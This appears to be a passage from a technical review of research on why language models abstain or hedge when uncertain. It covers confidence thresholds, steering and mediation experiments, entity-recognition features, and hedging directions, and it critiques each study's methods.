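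| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27% or 31% | 60.5% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 73.1% | 68% |

All four models were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer, so they were more likely to abstain on questions they would have got wrong. But the selection was crude. Per thousand questions, GPT-4o gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones when it could abstain. The paper's figures for Gemma's abstention rate are inconsistent.

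The researchers compared confidence with three other possible predictors of GPT-4o's abstentions. They measured the question's difficulty as GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different positions. They used how closely the question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia as a stand-in for how accessible the relevant knowledge was. The third predictor was a numerical summary of the question's wording and topic. Confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.106, against 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for the wording and topic summary, and 0.005 for the Wikipedia match. With all the predictors in one regression, the standardised effect of confidence was about nine times the next largest.

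A pseudo-R² of 0.106 is still low. It means that knowing GPT-4o's confidence in each answer reduces the log loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to what actually happened, by 10.6%. Predicting a 56.6% chance of abstention for every question gives an average loss of 0.684, and using the model's confidence lowers it to 0.612. Confidence predicted abstention better than the other predictors did, but it left most of the variation unexplained. The researchers reply that log-probability confidence is an imperfect readout of a richer internal state.

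The competing predictors were also fairly weak. The Wikipedia search found nothing for 320 of the 1,000 questions, which then received a score of zero. Wikipedia's contents are at best a rough guide to what a model has learned. None of the predictors measured whether the model recognised the subject of the question, which Ferrando and colleagues consider the main cause of abstention.

The result also has a simpler explanation. Abstaining meant outputting the token "5" instead of "1" to "4", and the prompt defined option 5 as the choice for questions without a clearly correct answer. A model could treat it as "none of the above" and pick whichever of the five options it assigned the highest probability. Low confidence in the real options would then predict abstention even if the model never compared its confidence with a threshold. This explanation is compatible with the researchers' formula,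 since they make no claim about implementation, but it makes the formula less informative about whether models monitor their own uncertainty.

The researchers tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The exclusion is reasonable, since so few abstentions left little for confidence to predict. However, they describe confidence-guided abstention as a "convergent solution across LLM implementations" based only on models that abstained often enough to study. Llama may have a very low confidence threshold for answering, or it may not compare its confidence with a threshold at all.

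### Steering Gemma towards answering or abstaining

For a causal test, the researchers steered Gemma at the last token of the prompt, just before it output its choice. They built the steering vector from the margin between answering and abstaining,

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,2,3,4\}} C_i - C_5$$

where $C_i$ is the log-probability confidence in option $i$ and option 5 is abstention. They contrasted 25 high-margin questions with 25 low-margin ones, and added the resulting vector in either direction, at up to 6% of the length of a typical hidden state, while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

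Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40 of 62. The effect peaked at layer 31. The baseline was the unsteered model rather than one steered with random vectors, but a generic disturbance would be unlikely to raise abstention for one sign of the vector and lower it for the other.

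As steering moved from low to high confidence, coverage (the share of questions answered) rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the additional answers were right about half the time. The fall in accuracy fits the idea that Gemma became willing to answer when it was less confident, but accuracy would probably also have fallen if steering had only made Gemma more inclined to answer, whatever its confidence.

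This ambiguity comes from how the vector was built. On the high-margin questions, Gemma's average confidence was 0.64 in the best real option and 0.12 in abstaining. On the low-margin questions, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The two groups therefore differed both in how confident Gemma was and in how close it was to abstaining. A vector that separates them may partly encode a tendency to choose option 5, and adding such a vector would change the abstention rate even if confidence played no role.

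The researchers defend their choice by arguing that a steering vector should come from the context where they apply it, and that only the prompt with the fifth option engages the model's decision about abstaining. That explains why they used the prompt, but they could have sorted the same questions by confidence in the real options alone. In a later study, Kumaran avoided the problem by taking a direction for stated confidence from hidden states that Gemma 4 31B produced before any mention of abstention. Steering along that direction also shifted the model's abstentions.

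The researchers steered only Gemma 3 27B in the four-phase experiment. GPT-4o's hidden states are not public, and the researchers accessed the DeepSeek and Qwen models through an outside provider. The evidence that confidence affects abstention in those three models is therefore correlational. The steering result shows that the direction can control whether Gemma abstains, but it doesn't show that Gemma relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

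### The mediation analysis

Steering might have changed abstention by changing Gemma's confidence, or by changing how much confidence Gemma required before it answered. To separate these possibilities, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Their first mediator was the net shift in confidence from abstaining to answering, relative to the same question without steering:

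$$M_1 = \Delta \max_{i \in \{1,2,3,4\}} C_i - \Delta C_5$$

Their second mediator, $M_2$, was the change in policy. They fitted two curves relating confidence in the best real option to the probability that Gemma abstains, one without steering and one with steering. $M_2$ is the difference between the two curves at the confidence Gemma had on each question.

They then regressed abstention on the steering strength $X$ and both mediators:

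$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{abstain}) = c'X + b_1 M_1 + b_2 M_2$$

One unit of steering towards high confidence lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82 in total. It raised the confidence measure $M_1$ by 0.11, and each unit of $M_1$ lowered the log-odds by 5.15. The effect through confidence was therefore −0.55 (calculated from unrounded estimates), or 67% of the total. The effect through the decision policy was −0.22, or 26%. The researchers conclude that steering worked mainly by moving confidence from abstention to the real options and left the decision policy largely unchanged. When they controlled for how difficult Gemma found each question, the share through confidence was 71%.

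The direct effect $c'$, which bypasses both mediators, was −0.32, or 39% of the total. Added to the mediators' 67% and 26%, this makes about 132%, so the mediators' shares don't leave only 7% for everything else. The researchers acknowledge that the parts need not add up to 100% in a logistic model, but they argue that the relative sizes are still meaningful.

A more serious problem is that $M_1$ contains the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always output its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when $C_5$ was higher than the confidence in every real option. Suppose the best real option has a probability of 0.37 without steering and abstention has 0.25, which are the averages in the experiment. Steering changes them to 0.31 and 0.34. Then $M_1 = -0.06 - 0.09 = -0.15$, and the margin between them goes from $+0.12$ to $-0.03$, so Gemma abstains. The margin without steering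 plus $M_1$ completely determines whether Gemma abstains. Predicting abstention from $M_1$ is therefore close to restating how Gemma chooses its output, and a large mediated share is almost guaranteed.

The researchers combined the two changes in confidence into one mediator because they were strongly correlated ($r = -0.89$). Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since the probabilities of the five options sum to one and any increase for abstention lowers the total for the others. Controlling for difficulty doesn't help, because the outcome is still part of the mediator.

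Another of the paper's analyses strengthens this objection. The researchers found that GPT-4o's confidence in the fourth phase, when the abstention option was present, already reflected the decision to abstain and was no longer the belief on which that decision was based, so they used confidence from the first phase to predict abstention. The mediation analysis, however, uses Gemma's confidence with the abstention option present. A cleaner test would steer Gemma on the four-option prompt, measure any change in its confidence in the best option, and check whether that change predicts which questions it declines under the same steering when it can abstain.

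### Telling the models what threshold to use

In the fourth phase, the researchers used the prompt to vary the confidence threshold for answering. They told the model to estimate privately, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be right, to output the answer if the estimate was above $T$%, and otherwise to output 5 to consult an all-knowing "oracle" model. They asked each of the 1,000 questions with $T$ from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They then predicted abstention from $T$, the model's confidence from the first phase and the question's difficulty.

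All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and less on questions where they had been more confident. A model that followed the instruction perfectly and had accurate confidence would be equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence equalled the threshold, and a one-point rise in confidence would offset a one-point rise in the threshold. The fitted models departed from this ideal in different ways.

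| Model | Points of threshold offset by one point of confidence | Instructed threshold at which it was indifferent, given 80% confidence | Pseudo-R² from the threshold alone | Pseudo-R² with confidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% | 0.105 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% | 0.342 | 0.368 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% | 0.092 | 0.128 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% | 0.111 | 0.207 |

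Suppose GPT-4o has 80% confidence in an answer and the prompt tells it to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. It should answer, but the fit, which has a policy temperature of 31 points, predicts a 53% chance that it abstains. The researchers suggest that such deviations reflect how a model implicitly weighs errors against unnecessary abstentions. All the steering evidence came from Gemma, where the instructed threshold accounted for most of the regression's explanatory power and confidence added only 0.026 to the pseudo-R².

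Gemma also needed a special prompt. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. It shows that Gemma can apply an instructed threshold when the prompt is suitably worded, but not that it ordinarily does.

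The instruction changes the threshold but not the confidence, so this phase gives causal evidence about the second stage only. The evidence here that confidence affects abstention is again a correlation between confidence in the first phase and later abstentions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much less flexibility when they gave models a reason to be cautious instead of a threshold. Their prompts offered one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a loss of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. With a confidence of $c$, answering is worthwhile when

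$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a model should be at least 50% confident before answering. The threshold rises to 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The researchers tested penalties up to 100 on questions ranging from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of expert questions. Abstention rates barely changed across ten models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 51%, far below the 91% or more needed to justify answering. Only 19% of its decisions matched the best choice given its stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

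Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave the models the threshold, whereas the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment had to work it out from the penalty. Under the two-stage model, the penalty should have raised $T$, but it didn't. Confidence $C$ could still affect abstention at whatever threshold a model has, but it has little effect when the model answers almost everything. Wang and colleagues also relied on stated confidence, and they note that a model's internal probability might fit its decisions better.

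### Two measures of confidence that each predict abstention

If abstention depended only on how strongly the model favoured one option over the others, other measures of confidence should add almost nothing to log-probability confidence in predicting abstention. To test this, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate prompt, to rate its confidence in its first-phase answers on their ten-category scale.

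Stated confidence was worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for log-probability confidence. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Each one improved the prediction of abstention in the second phase, even when the regression already included the other measure and the controls for difficulty, Wikipedia match and question wording.

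| Model | Pseudo-R² from the controls | With log-probability confidence | With stated confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

The same held with instructed thresholds, although stated confidence added almost nothing for DeepSeek there. Recalibrating the stated confidence didn't remove its contribution.

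The researchers infer that abstention draws on an evaluation of the answer as well as on the evidence used to select it, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order models, though they say their results don't establish this. The two measures could also complement each other if both are noisy readings of one underlying confidence, because combining readings with separate errors improves the prediction.

Gemma's hidden states at the last token before the answer seem to contain information about abstention that the two confidence measures miss. The researchers could decode both kinds of confidence from the states in the first phase, before the prompt mentioned abstention. Adding either measure to the hidden state barely improved the decoder's prediction of the other. The states also predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77 after controlling for both kinds of confidence.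 The correctness probe did not detect any information in this remaining signal about whether the answer was right. The signal also persisted after controls for difficulty, question wording and the full probability distribution over the four options.

Something in how Gemma processes the question and its options therefore helps predict abstention beyond what either measure of confidence captures. The researchers do not determine what this is. It could be a fuller version of confidence, as their account would suggest, or a different property, such as whether any option looks familiar.

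## The view that abstention depends on recognising the subject of the question

The signal that Kumaran, Daw and colleagues left unidentified might reflect whether the model recognises the subject of the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do I Know This Entity?* that this recognition plays a key part in whether a model abstains or invents an answer. On this view, a model declines a question about an unfamiliar person because it does not recognise the name, and it does so before evaluating any answer. In "When was the player LeBron James born?", the model processes the name before the word "born", so its hidden state at "James" can register whether the name is familiar but cannot depend on how the question ends.

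### Finding features for known and unknown names

A single hidden state mixes many properties. To separate them, Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j(h)\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j(h)$ is how strongly it is active in the hidden state $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the number of active directions, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers call each direction a feature and work out what it represents from the text that activates it. Unlike subtracting the averages of two sets of examples, this method doesn't require them to decide in advance which property to look for.

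The autoencoders came from the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A base model has learned only to continue text, and its developers have not yet tuned it to chat. The researchers asked these models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. For each feature, they then compared how often it was active on the last token of unknown and known names:

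$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. To find a general feature, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types of subject was highest. They found a feature for known names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*. The known-name feature was active on Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-name features were also more active than the known-name ones on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

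The features may track how much the model can recall about a subject rather than whether the name is familiar, because a subject counted as "known" if the model could supply at least two facts about it.

### Steering the features

The researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which its developers had tuned to decline some questions it couldn't answer. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, they added the feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention to nearly 100% for all four types of subject. Steering towards "known" lowered it only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

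They also changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and abstentions fell sharply. This edit removes a signal, whereas steering adds a large one, so the edit is better evidence that the chat model normally uses the direction to abstain. The steering vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states they altered, whereas those used by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues were at most 6% as long.

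Since the features came from the base model, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat tuning reused a recognition mechanism that already existed. They also found that in Gemma 2, attention heads in later layers, which fetch facts from the last token of a name, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering towards "unknown" reduced this attention even for known names.

If steering stops the model from retrieving facts about a person, it probably also lowers the model's confidence in any answer about that person. The threshold view would then also predict abstention, so the jump to nearly 100% doesn't show that recognition acts on abstention directly.

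### The default "can't answer" circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They built a substitute model that replaces the MLPs with sparse features much like an autoencoder's. This let them trace which features activate or suppress which others on a single prompt, and check the result by altering those features in the original model.

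Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, Haiku continued with pickleball. The name is unfamiliar and the sentence calls for a sport, so a model trained to continue text can do little but guess. When a user asked the same question in a chat, Haiku apologised and said it had no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that respond to chat formatting in general activate this group, as do features for unfamiliar names. The researchers infer that Haiku abstains by default when asked a question in a chat. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "basketball".

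Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name seemingly random sports, including chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt did not make Haiku abstain, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method also gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are chosen from those successes.

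The same circuit may explain some invented answers. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic study. None of the known-answer features were active on the Batson prompt, but several were active on the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually abstained. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model could not name one of his papers.

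### Replications and models that never abstain

Later experiments on open-weight models support a causal link between recognition and abstention, but they also show that a model can detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer.

The strongest replication, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), steered Google's Gemma 4 12B on questions in Polish about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. The steering direction was the difference between the average hidden states for famous athletes and for the other two groups.

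| Athletes | Abstention without steering | Steered towards "familiar" | Steered towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

The added vectors were about 13% of a hidden state's length for "familiar" and 39% for "unfamiliar", far less than Ferrando and colleagues needed. When steering stopped the abstentions, Gemma wrote fluent but invented biographies. Vectors of the same length in random directions never made it abstain, but they are a weak control because at these strengths they reduced every output to nonsense. Brzezinka also applied the vector at every token the model generated and tested it on the same athletes he had used to find the direction. The result shows that familiarity can control abstention in Gemma 4. As he notes, it doesn't establish that the model's own reading of the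 name does so when nobody intervenes.

Three other chat-tuned models in the same study never abstained in 1,600 answers each: Bielik 11B and PLLuM 12B, which their developers trained or adapted for Polish, and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. Yet probes on their hidden states separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. The models evidently had the information that a recognition mechanism would need, but their tuning had not connected it to abstention. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well a panel of models recognises names, also found that some models never abstained and always produced a confident biography, although abstention was generally more common for less recognisable names.

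Even in Gemma 4, abstention did not depend only on familiarity. The model declined to answer 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of those about real cities, although the cities ranged from popular to obscure. Brzezinka attributes this to extra caution about biographies.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes a model that answers by default, the reverse of Haiku. Qwen3 1.7B answered 784 questions and abstained on 147, all of them about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events and got about two thirds of them wrong. Asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong actor. Nearly every question about recent events mentioned a year, so Qwen may abstain in response to dates rather than unfamiliar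 subjects. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the recent-event questions it failed to answer correctly, which leads Kazei to group it with Haiku and Gemma 2. That inference is shaky because Llama could also have been responding to the dates.

When Kazei steered Qwen's hidden state towards abstention just before it answered, 97% of its previously wrong answers opened with wording such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30% became actual abstentions, because Qwen went on to give an answer in the other cases. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state had about the same effect. The direction therefore controls how a reply starts, and the model's ordinary text prediction produces the rest. Ferrando and colleagues counted abstentions by searching for stock phrases, so their near-100% abstention rate could include replies that start with an apology and still supply a fact.

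Steering Qwen in the opposite direction, away from abstention, did not uncover hidden knowledge. The strongest steering produced wrong answers to 77% of 30 questions that Qwen had declined. This is consistent with the invented biographies in Gemma 4 and suggests that abstention in these models mostly prevents guesses.

Some evidence suggests that the recognition mechanism works across languages. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the steering to Arabic, where Gemma wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering had an effect there too, so the features respond to whether the model has an answer, regardless of whether it is true.

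### Famous names with obscure facts, and obscure names with guessable facts

The two views predict the same behaviour for most questions, because models tend to have learned more about familiar subjects and so are more confident in their answers about them. Their predictions differ when the subject is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact, or when the subject is unfamiliar but the model can guess the fact.

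| Question | If abstention depends on recognition | If abstention depends on confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Answers | Answers |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Answers | Abstains if it has low confidence in every title |
| What country is Tedoso Hall (an invented landmark) in? | Abstains | Answers if one country seems likely enough |
| Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems (an invented company)? | Abstains | Abstains |

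The recognition view predicts Haiku's false answer about Karpathy. The answer counts against the threshold view only if the model had low confidence in the title, and Lindsey and colleagues did not report that confidence. The model may have assigned the title a high probability because the paper is famous and Karpathy is well known in the same field, deep learning.

That possibility is a general problem for the famous-name test. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that have little connection to the subject from those that come from a strong but misleading association with it. The model recalls the second kind by much the same internal process as a true answer. Methods that detect errors from internal states did poorly on these cases, with AUROCs of about 0.48 to 0.69 in LLaMA models. If a model's internal confidence is high when it makes such an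 error, both views predict that it will answer.

Brzezinka's earlier study of four Bielik models, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), compared recognising a person with getting facts about them right. Probes separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly in every model, including the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters. But under strict grading, that model was consistently correct about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the 11-billion-parameter model about only 19. A typical mistake was crediting the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. Within the famous group, right and wrong answers were much harder to tell apart, and the results varied between models. Familiarity with a person is therefore a poor guide to whether the model gets a particular fact right. The study can't settle what controls abstention, though, because the models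 declined only twice in 2,520 answers.

Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that might help a model abstain when it recognises a name but does not know the requested fact. The feature is active at the end of the question, once the model has read which fact the user wants, and it responds to text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Among questions that the chat model Gemma 2B answered, it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. This shows that some uncertainty about the requested fact is present before the model answers, but not that the model uses it to abstain.

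The best evidence on guessable facts comes from Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. They asked four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as a landmark's country or a company's CEO. The abstention rate varied a great deal between relations, and the researchers could predict the variation from how regular each relation was. If abstention depended only on recognising the subject, the rate should have been similar across relations, because all the subjects were unfamiliar.

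To measure regularity, they took real pairs of subjects and answers and fitted one linear map per relation, from the model's representation of the subject, $s$, to its representation of the answer, $o$:

$$\hat{o} = W s + b$$

They used cosine similarity on held-out pairs to measure how much closer the prediction $\hat{o}$ was to the true answer than $s$ was. This improvement was 0.94 for a landmark's country and 0.62 for a company's CEO. The larger the improvement, the more often the model invented an answer instead of abstaining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models. Lu and colleagues suggest that a regular relation lets a model produce a plausible answer even for a subject it has never encountered. One such answer placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States.

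This counts against a pure recognition account but supports the threshold view only indirectly. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the models had more confidence in their guesses for regular relations. The type of subject also changed with the relation, and Gemma 4 treated people and cities differently, which shows that type alone can affect abstention. The correlation remained after separate controls for how real the invented names looked to another language model, which makes it less likely that some types of name just seemed more familiar.

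Asking for different facts about the same name would avoid this problem. Suppose a user asks for the native language and birth year of an invented Polish person. When forced to answer, a model might put 90% on Polish but only 3% on any one year. If it gives the language but declines the year when allowed to abstain, its abstention depends on more than the name. If it declines both, either its threshold for answering is above 90% or its confidence in Polish is not enough to override the unfamiliar name.

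The two views could also both be right, if familiarity contributes to the confidence that the model compares with its threshold. Researchers could check this by steering familiarity and running the forced-answer test that Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did not include in their mediation analysis.

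## The view that hedging is controlled separately from uncertainty

A model that answers instead of abstaining can still express doubt in its wording. It might write "BSkyB's digital service launched in 1996" or "I think it launched in 1996". Ji and colleagues argue that a single direction in the hidden states controls how much doubt the wording expresses, and that this direction is only loosely connected to the model's uncertainty about the answer. On this view, a model that is quite unsure of the year may still leave out "I think".

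### Scoring hedges and comparing them with confidence

Ji and colleagues have a second model rate how decisive an answer sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. Their prompt gives four example answers, all to a question about the episode of the TV series *Criminal Minds* in which a character becomes a profiler. An answer that begins "I think" and names one episode scores 0.8. One that begins "I'm not really sure about this" and then names an episode scores 0.6, one that narrows the choice to two episodes scores 0.5, and one that names no episode scores 0. The hedging score is one minus the decisiveness, averaged over several sampled answers.

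This scale treats abstention as the strongest form of hedging, which affects the results below. Otherwise, model judges seem to be a reasonable stand-in for readers. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between human ratings of short texts and the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In 2024, Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva proposed that models should express uncertainty faithfully, which means that their wording should match their confidence in each claim. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses their measure. For an answer with claims $a_1, \dots, a_n$, faithfulness is

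$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |D(a_i) - C(a_i)|$$

where $D$ is decisiveness and $C$ is the model's confidence, often estimated as the share of sampled answers that agree with the claim. If six of ten samples give 1996, $C$ is 0.6. A plain "1996", with a decisiveness of 1, then has a faithfulness of 0.6, and "I think 1996", at 0.8, has a faithfulness of 0.8.

To score a whole model, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence, average $F$ within each bin and then average the bins. The 2025 paper treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence, which is correct if the model always sounds certain. But a model that gave every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, because confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1 are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. A model can therefore score higher just by hedging every answer more.

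Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that faithful hedging is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors. They simulated a model with a 25% error rate and a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. A model that hedges could give those answers and mark them as doubtful. Faithful hedging also doesn't require the model to know what is true. "I am confident" only has to mean that the model would give the same answer if asked again. A model that consistently gives the same answer could therefore faithfully sound certain even if that answer is wrong.

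Models usually fall short of this in ordinary prose. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged their wrong answers more than twice as often as their right ones, but still left most of the wrong ones unhedged. Some test questions left out what they referred to, so the models had to guess what the user meant. Only 27 of the 471 answers to these questions stated the model's assumption or mentioned the missing context.

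According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), most models hedge poorly under default prompts and improve with explicit prompting or fine-tuning. *MetaFaith* (2025) tested prompts meant to improve hedging, including one that tells the model it has a perfect internal sense of its own certainty. If such prompts make hedges follow confidence more closely, the model must already have had information about its uncertainty that it did not use when hedging by default.

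### The hedging direction

Ji and colleagues looked for a hedging direction in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using short factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. They told the models to answer in one sentence and to hedge if they were uncertain, so the scores measure how much the models hedge when asked to.

Llama 3.1 70B scored the answers for hedging. The researchers put questions with scores of at least 0.9 in one group and those with scores of at most 0.05 in another. At each layer, they took the difference between the groups' average hidden states at the last token of the question, which gave a direction for hedging. From the middle layers on, the two groups formed distinct clusters. The model has not yet answered at that token, so the direction must come from what the model computes while reading the question, not from an evaluation stored at the post-answer position.

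In the steering experiment, the researchers added a multiple of the direction at every token, across a range of middle and late layers. Adding the direction raised the hedging score in all three models and on all three datasets, and subtracting it lowered the score. Qwen responded least, which the researchers attribute to the larger norms of its hidden states, since a vector of fixed length changes them proportionally less.

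Language models had both labelled the examples and scored the steered answers, so the judges might have been responding to some property of the text other than hedging. To check, Ji and colleagues built a second direction without a judge, based on each answer's similarity to stock phrases such as "I'm clueless on this one". Steering Llama along this direction also raised the judge's hedging scores on TriviaQA. Using Mixtral 8x7B or Qwen2.5 72B as the judge instead of Llama 3.1 70B also produced nearly the same directions.

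The directions from the three datasets were similar in the middle and later layers, and steering with the one from TriviaQA also changed hedging on NQ-Open and PopQA. The direction is therefore unlikely to encode only the subject matter of one set of questions.

However, the way the researchers built the direction makes it doubtful that the direction is specific to hedging. An answer that starts with "I'm not really sure about this" but names an episode scores only 0.4 for hedging. A question's average score can reach 0.9 only if nearly all of its sampled answers are close to abstentions. The contrast was therefore mainly between questions the models declined and questions they answered without qualification.

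In one of their examples, hedging turns into abstention as steering gets stronger. Asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River, the unsteered model correctly named the Harlem. At steering strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, it expressed doubt but still named the Harlem. At 1.4, it wrote that it was "unable to verify the name" and gave no answer. Hedging may therefore be a mild form of abstention in these models. If so, the evidence about what causes abstention also applies to hedging.

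### Whether the direction carries uncertainty or style

Ji and colleagues compared hedging scores with semantic entropy to find out how closely hedging follows uncertainty. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.59 in the three smaller models. They were higher in Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers added in a later experiment.

| Model | Correlation on TriviaQA | On NQ-Open | On PopQA | Abstention rate on PopQA |
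|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 14.0% |

Hedging should be unrelated to semantic entropy if the direction controlled only style, and closely related to it if the direction conveyed the model's uncertainty. The correlations lie between these extremes, but some are weaker than the real relationship because of how the researchers measured it.

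One cause of the low correlations between hedging and semantic entropy is consistent abstention, where a model declines to answer in every sample. Asked which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding, a model said it didn't know in all ten samples. These answers had the same meaning, so their semantic entropy was zero, while their hedging score was close to the maximum. Ji and colleagues call this an artefact of using semantic entropy to measure uncertainty. About 31% of PopQA questions produced consistent abstentions, compared with 1.4% of TriviaQA questions, and the two models with the lowest correlations on PopQA abstained most often there. The artefact can't explain all the low correlations, because Mistral's correlation on NQ-Open was only 0.24 with an abstention rate of 6.1%.

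Random error in the measurements also weakens correlations. In one example, four sampled answers agreed that Auroras Encore won the 2013 Grand National but gave different details about the jockey and the finishing time, and the semantic entropy came out at 1.83. If $\rho_H$ and $\rho_S$ are the shares of variance in hedging scores and semantic entropy that are not random error, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_H\,\rho_S}$$

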